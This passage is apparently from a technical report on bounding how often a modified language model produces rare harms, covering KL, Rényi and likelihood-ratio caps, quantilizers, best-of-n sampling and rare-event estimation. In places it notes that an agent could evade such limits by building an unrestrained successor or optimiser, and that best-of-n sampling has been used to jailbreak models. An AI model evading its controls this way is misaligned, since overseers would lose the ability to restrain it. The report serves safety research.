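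Let T be the demonstrator's true policy and P_α the cautious imitator. If T is among the hypotheses the imitator keeps, P_α never gives an action a higher probability than T does. Every ratio Q(x)/P_α(x) is then at least as large as Q(x)/T(x), so D(Q‖P_α) is at least D(Q‖T). Any upper bound on D(Q‖P_α) therefore also bounds D(Q‖T), a guarantee that an ordinary imitator doesn't provide. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator keeps T at every step, where w is its initial weight on T.

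This returns us to the original problem of a KL budget around a trusted distribution. The agent never does anything the demonstrator never does, but the exact bound still allows large increases in the probability of anything the demonstrator rarely does.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. For one recommendation, the hypotheses still under consideration gave probabilities from 11 to 44 per cent, and the imitator used the lowest, 11 per cent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4 per cent of the steps where a client wanted something. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

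The theoretical guarantee on requests for help is much weaker. The expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite, so requests become rare in the long run, but the bound on the sum includes a factor of 1/α³. In the toy problem α was 10⁻¹⁴, so that factor is 10⁴². The designer also has to choose α well below w without knowing w, and the set of hypotheses has to include the demonstrator's exact policy.

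The imitator's caution also uses up the KL budget. If the remaining hypotheses agree on only half the probability at some step, then any agent that acts at that step without help incurs a divergence of at least log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the imitator gives every action zero probability, the agent can't act at all. The agent must therefore be able to stop and ask for help, and a person must be available to give it. Cohen and colleagues add that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far the agent can surpass people.

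The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version for a language model. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the likely explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour.

A later design, from Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), drops the KL limit and targets unprecedented events directly. The agent believes its reward could fall as low as −L, although its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. When its forecast of future reward drops below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning never brings about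 a simple event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the event's description.

The agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor, and it hands control to a mentor less and less often. However, it isn't computable, and it can't tell good novelty from bad, so it avoids harmless achievements that are beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop.

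## Estimating the base harm rate and the divergence from samples

The bounds assume that the base harm rate p and the divergence D(Q‖P) are known, but a developer has to estimate both from a limited number of outputs. Errors in p have little effect on the bounds. A divergence estimated from samples is much less reliable, because it can be close to zero even for a model that does harm ten thousand times as often as its base model.

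### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a developer draws n independent outputs from the base model and finds none harmful. If the true harm rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). That probability is 5 per cent when np is log 20, or about 3. After a clean test, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n. Putting this limit into the exact bound gives the permitted harm:

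| Clean samples | Upper limit on p | Permitted harm at 0.1 nats | Permitted harm at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 13% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 2.8% | 18% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 1.3% | 10.5% |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 0.86% | 7.3% |

With a KL budget of 1 nat, adding 99 million clean samples (samples with no harmful event) lowers the upper bound on the probability of harm only from 10.5 to 7.3 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take about 3 × 10⁴⁶ clean samples.

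Because of the same logarithm, errors in p change the bound only slightly. If the base rate is really one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the permitted probability of harm at 1 nat is 11.8 per cent instead of 9.5. Requiring 99.9 per cent confidence raises the limit on p from 3/n to 6.9/n, and the bound for a million samples from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent. If instead the judge that checks the outputs misses half of the harmful ones, the bound rises from 10.5 to 11.2 per cent. But if the judge never recognises some kind of harm, no number of samples gives any information about how often it occurs.

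If the test finds harm, a binomial confidence interval replaces the 3/n rule. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 give a 95 per cent interval for p from 0.048 to 0.18 per cent. With a KL budget of 1 nat, the probability of harm can reach 19.5 per cent at the lower end of that interval and 24.7 per cent at the upper end.

The developer also has to specify the test in advance, because a base model with a harm rate of 3/n passes one test in twenty. A developer who keeps drawing new sets of n outputs until one has no harmful outputs has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

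### Harms too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. With a KL budget of 1 nat, the maximum probability of harm is 5.2 per cent for the first and 2.4 per cent for the second, so a method that can tell them apart would be useful.

The classic method for estimating a low harm rate under P is importance sampling. It draws samples from a proposal distribution R that produces harmful outputs more often than P does, and weights each harmful output x by P(x)/R(x). The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples equals the harm rate in expectation, provided that R can produce every harmful output that P can.

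Wu and Hilton tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined the rare event as the model's top prediction being a particular token, given a random input whose tokens were drawn independently. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then estimated these probabilities with each method, using only 65,536 runs of the model.

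Two of the methods used importance sampling, shifting the inputs towards tokens that made the target more likely. Another split the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts. It treated the parts as independent and combined parts from different inputs, which turns n samples into n² synthetic ones. Importance sampling did best and recombination second. Fitting a bell curve did barely better than guessing a constant.

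Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that prints a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Their experiments also leave out the harms people worry about most, which usually take many tokens to produce.

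*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton's scoring had reduced the effect of these zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event through a series of easier thresholds. A one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before. At each step the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and moves the copies around at random. It assumes that the activations follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more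 scattered, and some were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tail. Recombination tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events, which is the safer error for a harm bound.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Other work holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often a model's sampled answers are harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a less safe version of the same model as the proposal distribution. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to discourage refusals, then bring the altered model closer to the original by mixing the two models' predictions or switching back to the original after the first few tokens.

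Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Importance sampling generally agreed with these brute-force estimates with a tenth as many samples. The comparison excludes requests for which brute force found no harm, so it doesn't test the method's smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge.

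In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause many partly written answers at intervals and group them by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then copy answers in the groups that seem more likely to end in harm and remove some from crowded groups. Each answer has a weight, which they adjust to keep its group's total weight the same. The estimated harm rate is the total weight of the harmful answers. This estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but better grouping makes it more precise.

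In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, one of the best versions of the method estimated this rate at 1.25 in 100,000 on average, with a spread of 2.07 in 100,000 between runs. The average was accurate, but a single run could be badly wrong. Plain sampling would need only about twice as many samples to be as precise.

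The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues drew samples for a narrow definition of toxicity and reused them for a much broader one. Estimates from the versions guided by internal activations were within about 2 per cent of the true probability on average. Angell and colleagues' method, reused the same way, gave less than half the true probability because its proposal distribution concentrated on the original kind of harm.

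A safety guarantee requires an upper confidence limit on the true probability p, which an unbiased estimate alone does not provide. An unbiased estimator can return zero in almost every run, as long as it occasionally returns a very large number. If the estimate is never negative, Markov's inequality gives a lower limit on p, because the estimate exceeds 20p at most 5 per cent of the time.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

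*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts the highest probability of a harmful answer to any prompt when a model receives far more prompts than its developer tested. The method estimates this probability for each test prompt and extrapolates from the ten highest values. It assumes that −log π(n) falls as a power of n, where one prompt in n has a probability of a harmful answer above π(n).

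Suppose the level for one prompt in n is e⁻²⁰, about 2 in a billion, when n is 100, and e⁻¹⁰, about 5 in 100,000, when n is 1,000. The logarithm of the level has halved with a tenfold increase in n. If this pattern continues, the forecast level is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, for one prompt in 10,000 and 8 per cent for one in 100,000.

Most of their misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence about a dangerous chemical or biological substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes and models they tested, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third were too low. An error of a factor of ten is tolerable in the exact bound if the harm stays rare. The forecasts assume that the ten worst test prompts show the shape of the tail and that future prompts come from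 the same distribution as the test prompts.

### A sampled divergence that misses the harm

The usual way to estimate D(Q‖P) is to draw outputs from Q and average their log ratios. Suppose the base harm rate is one in a million, and Q is the worst-case distribution with a harm rate of 1 per cent. The true divergence is 0.082 nats. The probability that a sample of 100 outputs from Q contains no harmful ones is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In a sample with no harmful outputs, every output is slightly less likely under Q than under P, so the estimated divergence is about −0.01 nats.

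A negative estimate of a quantity that can't be negative is at least a hint of trouble. Training software often uses an estimator without this flaw. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas. With r = P(x)/Q(x) and x drawn from Q, they are

k1 = −log r, k2 = ½(log r)², k3 = (r − 1) − log r.

The first is the ordinary log ratio. The third has the same average, because r − 1 averages zero under Q, but it is never negative. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), practitioners often prefer k3 for its lower variance, and implementations of GRPO use it. In the example, the three formulas give:

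| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each harmless output | −0.010 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Each harmful output | 9.21 | 42.4 | 8.21 |
| Average over Q | 0.082 | 0.42 | 0.082 |

If none of the 100 sampled outputs is harmful, the k2 and k3 estimates are both 0.00005 nats, about 1,600 times too small. They also look precise, because all the harmless outputs have the same ratio in this example, so the 100 values are identical and their standard error is zero.

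Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. When the two distributions were very close together, k3 had about a fourteenth of k1's standard deviation. Most of the noise in that case comes from small positive and negative log ratios, which the r − 1 term largely cancels. Here the noise comes from whether the sample happens to include a rare output with a huge log ratio, and no formula can correct for that output's absence. When the output does appear, r is almost zero, so the r − 1 term subtracts only about 1 from a log ratio of 9.21, and the standard deviation falls by just 11 per cent.

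The developer needs about 300 outputs from Q for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. But if a judge checks 300 outputs and finds them all harmless, the 3/n rule already puts Q's harm rate below about 1 per cent. For this harm, the sampled divergence therefore adds little to testing Q directly. Its one advantage is that a very large log ratio can flag a harmful output that the judge doesn't recognise.

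### Computing the divergence at each token

The k3 estimator can also be much noisier than the plain average. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the original. The plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The occasional negative review was far more likely under the original model, which made r very large.

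Amini and colleagues instead sample a text from Q and, at each position, compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. By the chain rule, the expected sum of these divergences equals the divergence between the models over whole texts. This estimate is never negative, takes little extra computation and can't have a higher variance than the plain average. In the film-review test, it reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

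This solves the problem in the example if the first token decides whether the output is harmful. In that case, a single sample gives exactly 0.082 nats, because every sample includes the first position and the calculation there covers all possible tokens.

The estimate can still miss harm that follows a rare opening. Suppose both models begin with a certain phrase 1 per cent of the time. After that phrase, the base model causes harm one time in 10,000 and Q always does. The models are otherwise identical. The overall harm rates are again one in a million and 1 per cent. The divergence is 0.092 nats, all of which comes from text after the rare phrase. A sample of 100 texts has a 37 per cent chance of not including the phrase, in which case the estimate is exactly zero.

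An outside auditor who can only sample from the base model has a harder problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that even with complete knowledge of Q, no method that works for all distributions can use N samples from P to show with high confidence that D(Q‖P) is above log N. Suppose P were replaced by a mixture that samples from Q with probability 1/N and from P otherwise. All N samples would still come from P about 37 per cent of the time, so the auditor couldn't reliably tell the two apart, yet the divergence of Q from the mixture is at most log N. With a million samples, the auditor can't show with high confidence that the divergence is above 13.8 nats. Samples alone also can't prove that the divergence is small, because it is infinite if Q can produce any output that P can't.

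### What a sound certificate needs

To certify a limit on harm, a developer needs an upper confidence limit on p and a limit on the divergence that doesn't depend on which outputs were sampled. If the system has few possible outputs, such as choices from a menu, the developer can compute the divergence exactly by summing over all of them. For longer text, the system has to enforce the divergence limit as it generates the text, because there are too many possible prefixes to check.

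Cohen and colleagues' agent limited its divergence by mixing its predictions with the base model's, and best-of-n sampling has a built-in limit on divergence. A limit of 0.0001 nats on every token keeps a response of up to 1,000 tokens within 0.1 nats in total. If a million samples from the base model contain no harm, enforcing a budget of 0.1 nats limits the probability of harm to 1.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

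That figure is an average over prompts like those in the test, so the test prompts have to match the ones the system will receive. They can be drawn from past traffic, but users may change how they ask, and even innocent changes in wording can affect the harm rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about 0.9 times in a million to the original wording and 19 per cent of the time to the worst rewording. A budget of 0.1 nats would allow harmful answers up to 1.2 per cent of the time for the original wording and 38 per cent for the worst rewording.

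## Stronger limits on the likelihood ratio

A KL budget allows a small share of outputs to have very large likelihood ratios, and these outputs can include rare harms. Stricter limits restrict the ratios more directly. If the base harm rate is one in a million, a KL budget of 2 nats permits a harm probability of up to 17.9 per cent. Applying the same limit to the Rényi divergence of order 2 lowers this to about 0.25 per cent, and applying it to the log of the likelihood ratio for every output lowers it to 0.0007 per cent.

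### Capping the ratio

The max-divergence D∞(Q‖P) is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio that any output has. By definition, Q(x) is at most e^(D∞) P(x) for every output x. Adding this up over the harmful outputs gives

q ≤ p · e^(D∞).

If the log likelihood ratio is capped at 2 nats, no output can become more than about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the base model, so a harm with a base probability of one in a million stays below 7.4 in a million. The bound is proportional to the base probability p, so it falls tenfold if the harm is ten times less likely under the base model.

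The same argument covers harms of varying severity. Under a cap, the average severity can grow by a factor of at most e^(D∞), however heavy the distribution's tail. In the earlier example, where harms ten times as large were a hundred times as rare, a KL budget of 0.01 nats allowed the expected harm to rise from 2 to at least 241,000, while a cap of 0.01 nats keeps it below 2.03.

Caps on the log-likelihood ratio add up over tokens, as KL budgets do. A cap of 0.01 nats per token allows 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so the probability of an event could rise by a factor of about 22,000. A harm with a one-in-a-million probability could then reach 2.2 per cent, compared with 76 per cent under a KL budget of 10 nats.

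### Rényi limits

Rényi divergences lie between KL divergence and the cap. For an order α above 1,

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_P[ (Q(x)/P(x))^α ].

The Rényi divergence of order 2, D₂, is the easiest to interpret. KL divergence is the average of the log likelihood ratio over outputs drawn from Q, and D₂ is the logarithm of the average ratio. The average ratio is far more sensitive to a few huge values than the average log ratio is. The worst-case distribution for a KL budget of 2 nats has an order-2 divergence of 10.4 nats and a max-divergence of 12.1 nats.

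The divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a limit at a higher order is at least as strict as the same limit at a lower one.

To bound harm, write Q(H) as the average under P of the harm indicator times the likelihood ratio. Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, bounds this average by

(E_P[1_H])^((α−1)/α) · (E_P[(Q/P)^α])^(1/α).

The first average is p, and the second is e^((α−1)D_α), so

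q ≤ (p · e^(D_α))^((α−1)/α).

Atar and Merhav (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Applications of the Logarithmic Probability Comparison Bound*, give this inequality in logarithmic form and note that conditioning P on the event turns it into an equality. In that case, harm is certain and every D_α equals log(1/p). At lower limits, the inequality is slightly loose because it ignores the harmless outputs. Keeping them gives the exact condition

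q^α p^(1−α) + (1 − q)^α (1 − p)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D_α).

A two-level distribution, the kind that is worst for a KL budget, also reaches this limit. For order 2 in the running example, Hölder's inequality gives 0.27 per cent and the exact condition gives 0.25 per cent. The table shows the exact permitted harm at each order for a limit of 2 nats.

| Order | Permitted harm at p = 10⁻⁶ | Fall in permitted harm if the base is a million times safer |
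|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 17.9% | 2.2-fold |
| 1.1 | 10.6% | 4.7-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.4% | 100-fold |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1,000-fold |
| 5 | 0.0079% | 63,000-fold |
| Infinite (cap) | 0.00074% | 1,000,000-fold |

The exponent (α − 1)/α determines how much a safer base helps. It is 1 for the cap, 1/2 for order 2, and 0 for order 1, where Hölder's inequality rules out no value of q. The exact condition still gives a bound at order 1. Both of its sides approach 1 as α falls to 1, so we compare their rates of change. This gives the familiar condition d(q‖p) ≤ D(Q‖P), which contains log(1/p) because that is the rate at which p^(1−α) changes as α approaches 1.

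Order 2 is equivalent to another common measure, the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the likelihood ratio under P:

χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[ (Q/P − 1)² ] = e^(D₂) − 1.

The rise in harm, q − p, is the covariance under P between the ratio and the harm indicator. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the product of their standard deviations:

q ≤ p + √( p(1 − p) χ² ).

This is the exact order-2 bound whenever the right-hand side is at most 1. The bound also extends to severity scores, whose average can rise by at most their standard deviation times √χ². If severity has infinite variance, as in the heavy-tailed example, an order-2 limit doesn't bound expected harm.

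### Why engineers use Rényi divergence for rare events

Engineers and statisticians face a similar problem when they calculate the probability of a rare failure from a model P that may differ slightly from the real system Q. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) found that the Donsker–Varadhan formula is not useful here, because it bounds an ordinary average under Q by the logarithm of an exponential average under P, whereas a rare probability is best measured on a logarithmic scale. Their paper, *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, generalises the formula to have logarithms on both sides, with Rényi divergence in place of KL.

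The difference grows with the size of the system. Suppose a failure has a base probability of p = e^(−0.1n) over n independent steps, and the divergence between system and model is at most 0.01 nats per step. A limit on KL divergence allows a failure probability of 11.8 per cent at 200 steps and 10.3 per cent at 1,000, because the total budget grows in proportion to log(1/p). If the same limit applies to the order-2 divergence, the failure probability is at most 0.012 per cent at 200 steps and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ at 1,000. Atar and colleagues apply their bounds to the probability that a queue overflows its buffer, which also falls exponentially.

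If the whole family of divergences is known, there is no need to choose an order in advance. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, take the best bound over all orders:

log q ≤ min over α > 1 of (α − 1)/α · ( D_α − log(1/p) ).

(They and Atar's group define Rényi divergence with an extra factor of 1/α, which the formulas here leave out.)

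Dupuis and colleagues show that the result is informative only if D(Q‖P) is below log(1/p). D_α is never below the KL divergence, so if the KL divergence is log(1/p) or more, the bracket is non-negative at every order and the bound is at least 1. If the KL divergence is below log(1/p) and D_α is finite for some order above 1, an order close enough to 1 makes the bracket negative and the bound less than 1. For a one-in-a-million harm, the threshold is 13.8 nats, which is also the smallest KL budget that allows the harm to become certain.

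For two normal distributions of equal width whose means are two standard deviations apart, the KL divergence is 2 nats and D_α is 2α nats. A cap on the likelihood ratio is no help here, because the ratio has no upper limit. For an event with a base rate of one in a million, the KL divergence alone gives a limit of 17.9 per cent. Using D_α lowers the limit to 0.74 per cent at order 2 and to 0.50 per cent at the best order, about 2.6. The highest probability such an event can actually have is 0.29 per cent.

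### Sampling from the top of the base

Some selection rules impose a cap automatically. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one called a quantilizer. It ranks the base distribution's outputs by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction f, keeping their relative probabilities. This is conditioning on the top fraction, so no output's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/f, and

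q ≤ p/f.

A quantilizer that uses the top tenth has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most one in 100,000, while the KL figure alone would permit 20 per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, states the guarantee as a limit on expected cost, which for the top tenth is at most ten times that of the base.

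Sampling from the top fraction f of the base distribution, ranked by utility, maximizes expected utility among all rules with the same cap on the likelihood ratio. This is because expected utility is highest when the output with the highest utility gets the largest probability the cap allows, then the next highest does, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The outputs chosen this way are exactly the top fraction f.

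An agent under some other limit might evade it by building an unrestrained optimiser and handing over the task. A quantilizer could do this too, but one that samples from the top tenth of its base distribution is at most ten times as likely to do so as an agent sampling from the whole distribution. If that agent would almost never hand over the task, the quantilizer would rarely do so.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a condition that the cost guarantee needs. It splits true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part consists only of costs, and these average at most k under the base, they average at most k/f under a quantilizer. The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be a large benefit, because a small average cost may then consist of a large benefit and a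 slightly larger harm, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful outputs and discard the beneficial ones. Carey proves that with no limit on hidden costs or benefits, only copying the base exactly has any guarantee. The bound on the probability of harm doesn't need this condition, because it uses only the cap.

Carey also tested the idea on three computer games in which the given reward differed from true performance. In one, a hopping robot received a reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the optimising agents in all three games. In the hopping game, a quantilizer trained on the top 1 per cent of human demonstrations also did much better than plain imitation of the demonstrations, but those trained on larger fractions gained little. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse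 than imitation, even though one of these, a pinball game, was the only one that met the condition for the cost guarantee.

These agents were neural networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated a quantilizer. Such a network may exceed the cap by giving some output far more than 1/f times its base probability.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If an agent picks from the top tenth of actions at each of six steps, each step can make an action up to ten times more likely. Together these factors multiply to a million, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million sequence certain. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

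### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling has a cap of log n. Beirami and colleagues give its distribution exactly when no two outputs have the same reward. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns x when all n draws score no higher than x but not all score strictly lower, so

Q(x) = F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n.

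This difference is P(x) = F(x) − F⁻(x) times a sum of n terms, each at most 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n, so the probability of any harmful event can grow by at most a factor of n.

The same procedure looks very different depending on which divergence a developer reports. For n = 16 and a base harm rate of one in a million, the three measures give:

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-16 | Harm it permits |
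|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 16.5% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 2.11 nats | 0.27% |
| Max-divergence | 2.77 nats | 0.0016% |

The last row is the best guide, because it shows that even a reward model that scores harm above everything else can't push the rate above 16 in a million. This protection depends on keeping n small. With 10,000 draws, best-of-n with this reward model would return harm about 1 per cent of the time. Beirami and colleagues note that others have used best-of-n to jailbreak models effectively.

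A quantilizer with f = 1/16 has the same cap on the likelihood ratio as best-of-16 and selects slightly better. If each output is rare, the quantilizer's answer scores higher than a random draw from the base 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 94.1 per cent for best-of-16. But best-of-n is simpler to run, because it only requires ranking its own draws, while this quantilizer requires the score that marks the top sixteenth of the base.

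### When very large ratios are rare

A cap on the likelihood ratio may be stricter than a developer needs. If a few outputs exceed a given ratio but Q produces them very rarely, most of the protection remains.

This idea comes from work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. They call the model near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its divergence from that work's safe model stays within a limit. The safe model corresponds to P, and the harmful event is an output substantially similar to the protected work.

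The choice of divergence matters when the text is long. Suppose the safe model would reproduce a text by chance with probability e^(−300), and the limit is 20 nats. If the limit caps the log-likelihood ratio, the probability of copying is at most e^(−280). If it only bounds the KL divergence, the constrained model could copy the text 6.7 per cent of the time.

Vyas and colleagues show that a KL limit works almost as well as a cap if the log ratio stays near its average. Suppose that, for outputs drawn from Q, the log ratio is within a fraction ε of its average D(Q‖P) except with probability δ. Then

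q ≤ p · e^((1+ε)D(Q‖P)) + δ.

The proof splits harmful outputs by their ratios as before, but uses δ in place of the limit from Markov's inequality. In the running example, with a KL divergence of 2 nats, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 per cent, the bound is 0.102 per cent. δ makes up nearly all of this bound because the outputs with unusually large ratios might all be harmful.

If a developer samples about 3,000 outputs from Q and none has a log ratio above 3, they can be 95 per cent confident that Q produces outputs with a ratio that high less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Judging 3,000 outputs directly for harm, and finding none, gives almost the same limit on harm. But the ratio test also covers harms that a judge would miss, as long as the developer has an upper limit on their base rate.

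Vyas and colleagues also have a way to turn a model into one with a cap, which *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) summarises. The system draws an output, rejects it if its log ratio exceeds a threshold κ, and draws again until it accepts one. If it accepts a fraction ν of its draws, rescaling raises every surviving ratio by 1/ν, and the cap is

κ + log(1/ν).

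This is surprisingly effective when applied to a harm budget. By the earlier version of Markov's inequality, a model within 2 nats of KL divergence has log ratios above 5 on at most 47 per cent of its outputs. Rejecting those outputs limits the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 0.028 per cent, even if the unfiltered model was the worst possible. In practice the filter would usually reject far fewer outputs. For the worst-case distribution, it would reject only the harmful 17.9 per cent.

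Another method from the same paper splits the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For any protected work, at least one model is therefore trained without it. The method then combines the models by giving every output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the results add up to one. If the total variation distance between the two models is V, the log of the likelihood ratio between the combined model and either of the two is at most −log(1 − V). At V = 0.5, no output is more than twice as likely under the combined model as under either of the two.

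*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable word-for-word copying, even with a cap on the likelihood ratio. In one construction, each prompt in a fixed series extracts a few more bits of the training data. Every answer stays within the limit for its prompt, but the limits add up. With 20 nats per prompt, 15 prompts have a combined allowance of 300 nats, enough for the whole text in the example above. In another construction, a prompt that contains only a work's unprotected ideas makes the model reproduce the work itself. The guarantee is strong on a given prompt only if the cap and the safe model's own probability of copying are both small on that prompt.

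### Changing the penalty

Developers who train with a penalty can also replace KL divergence with chi-squared. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal likelihood ratio grows exponentially with reward. For a penalty of β times χ²(Q‖P), setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a straight line instead:

Q(x)/P(x) = max( 0, 1 + (r(x) − c)/(2β) ),

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, c can't be negative, so no ratio exceeds 1 + r_max/(2β). With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, this is a factor of 6. The corresponding factor for a KL penalty is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

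The coefficients of the KL and chi-squared penalties aren't directly comparable, so it is fairer to compare the penalties after tuning both to the same result. Suppose good answers have a reward of 1 and a base rate of 1 per cent, and ordinary answers have a reward of 0. Either penalty raises the probability of good answers to 50 per cent when β is about 0.22 for KL and 0.010 for chi-squared. A harmful output with the same reward would also become 50 times as likely under both.

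Suppose the example also includes a harmful output that exploits a flaw in the reward model and has a reward of 3 and a base rate of one in a million. Training with the KL penalty raises its probability to 33 per cent, while training with the chi-squared penalty raises it to only 0.015 per cent. The chi-squared penalty therefore helps most when the reward model makes large errors on rare outputs.

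### Training a base to survive later changes

A different approach keeps the KL budget and changes the base. Sabbaghi and colleagues, whose search for the worst policy within an average KL budget came up earlier, train a model so that its average reward stays high even under that policy. For a fixed prompt, this amounts to maximising

−λ log E_P[ e^(−r(x)/λ) ],

where P is now the model in training, and a smaller λ corresponds to a larger budget. For large λ, this is approximately the average reward minus the variance divided by 2λ, so training favours models whose answers are consistently good. The method is a modification of GRPO and needs no extra computation.

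If the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, then λ = 0.2, which worked best in their safety experiments, makes very rare harmful answers count about 29 times as much as in the plain average. But training can respond only to answers it samples, and with the usual 4 to 16 per prompt, a harm that occurs once in a million answers will hardly ever appear.

In the experiments, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave Mistral and Qwen models safety training, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions or school mathematics. Afterwards, the models trained with the new method refused harmful requests more often than those trained with standard GRPO. They learned the new tasks about as well, so the difference didn't come from learning less. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Mistral scored 56.2 per cent on the relevant test with the new method and 55.5 per cent with GRPO.

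The clearest figures come from an experiment on ability rather than safety. Models trained on mathematics scored about 73 per cent on a standard test before they were fine-tuned on code. Afterwards, the GRPO model scored 42.3 per cent and the best of the new models scored 64.5 per cent, although their coding scores were nearly identical.

These results show that training can make a model less fragile under ordinary fine-tuning, but the exact bound still applies. For a yes/no harm on a given prompt, robust training can lower the harm the bound permits only by lowering p, and the gain is again logarithmic.

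Sabbaghi and colleagues derive the worst case for a family of divergences before choosing KL. With a chi-squared limit of ρ, the average reward can fall by at most √ρ times its standard deviation. If the base model's harm rate p is small, reducing it lowers the worst-case increase in harm roughly in proportion to √p. A chi-squared limit would be a stronger target for robust training, if we could rely on later fine-tuning to stay within it.

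### The price in useful outputs

These limits apply equally to good and bad outputs. The probability of a good answer can rise from 1 per cent to 58 per cent with a KL budget of 2 nats, to 26 per cent with the same budget for Rényi divergence of order 2, and to only 7.4 per cent if the log likelihood ratio is capped at 2 nats. The KL budget allows up to best-of-19 sampling, but the cap allows only up to best-of-7.

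A developer can recover the lost usefulness by raising the stricter limits. The next table sets each limit just high enough for a good answer to reach a probability of 50 per cent, then gives the highest probability that limit allows for a one-in-a-million harm.

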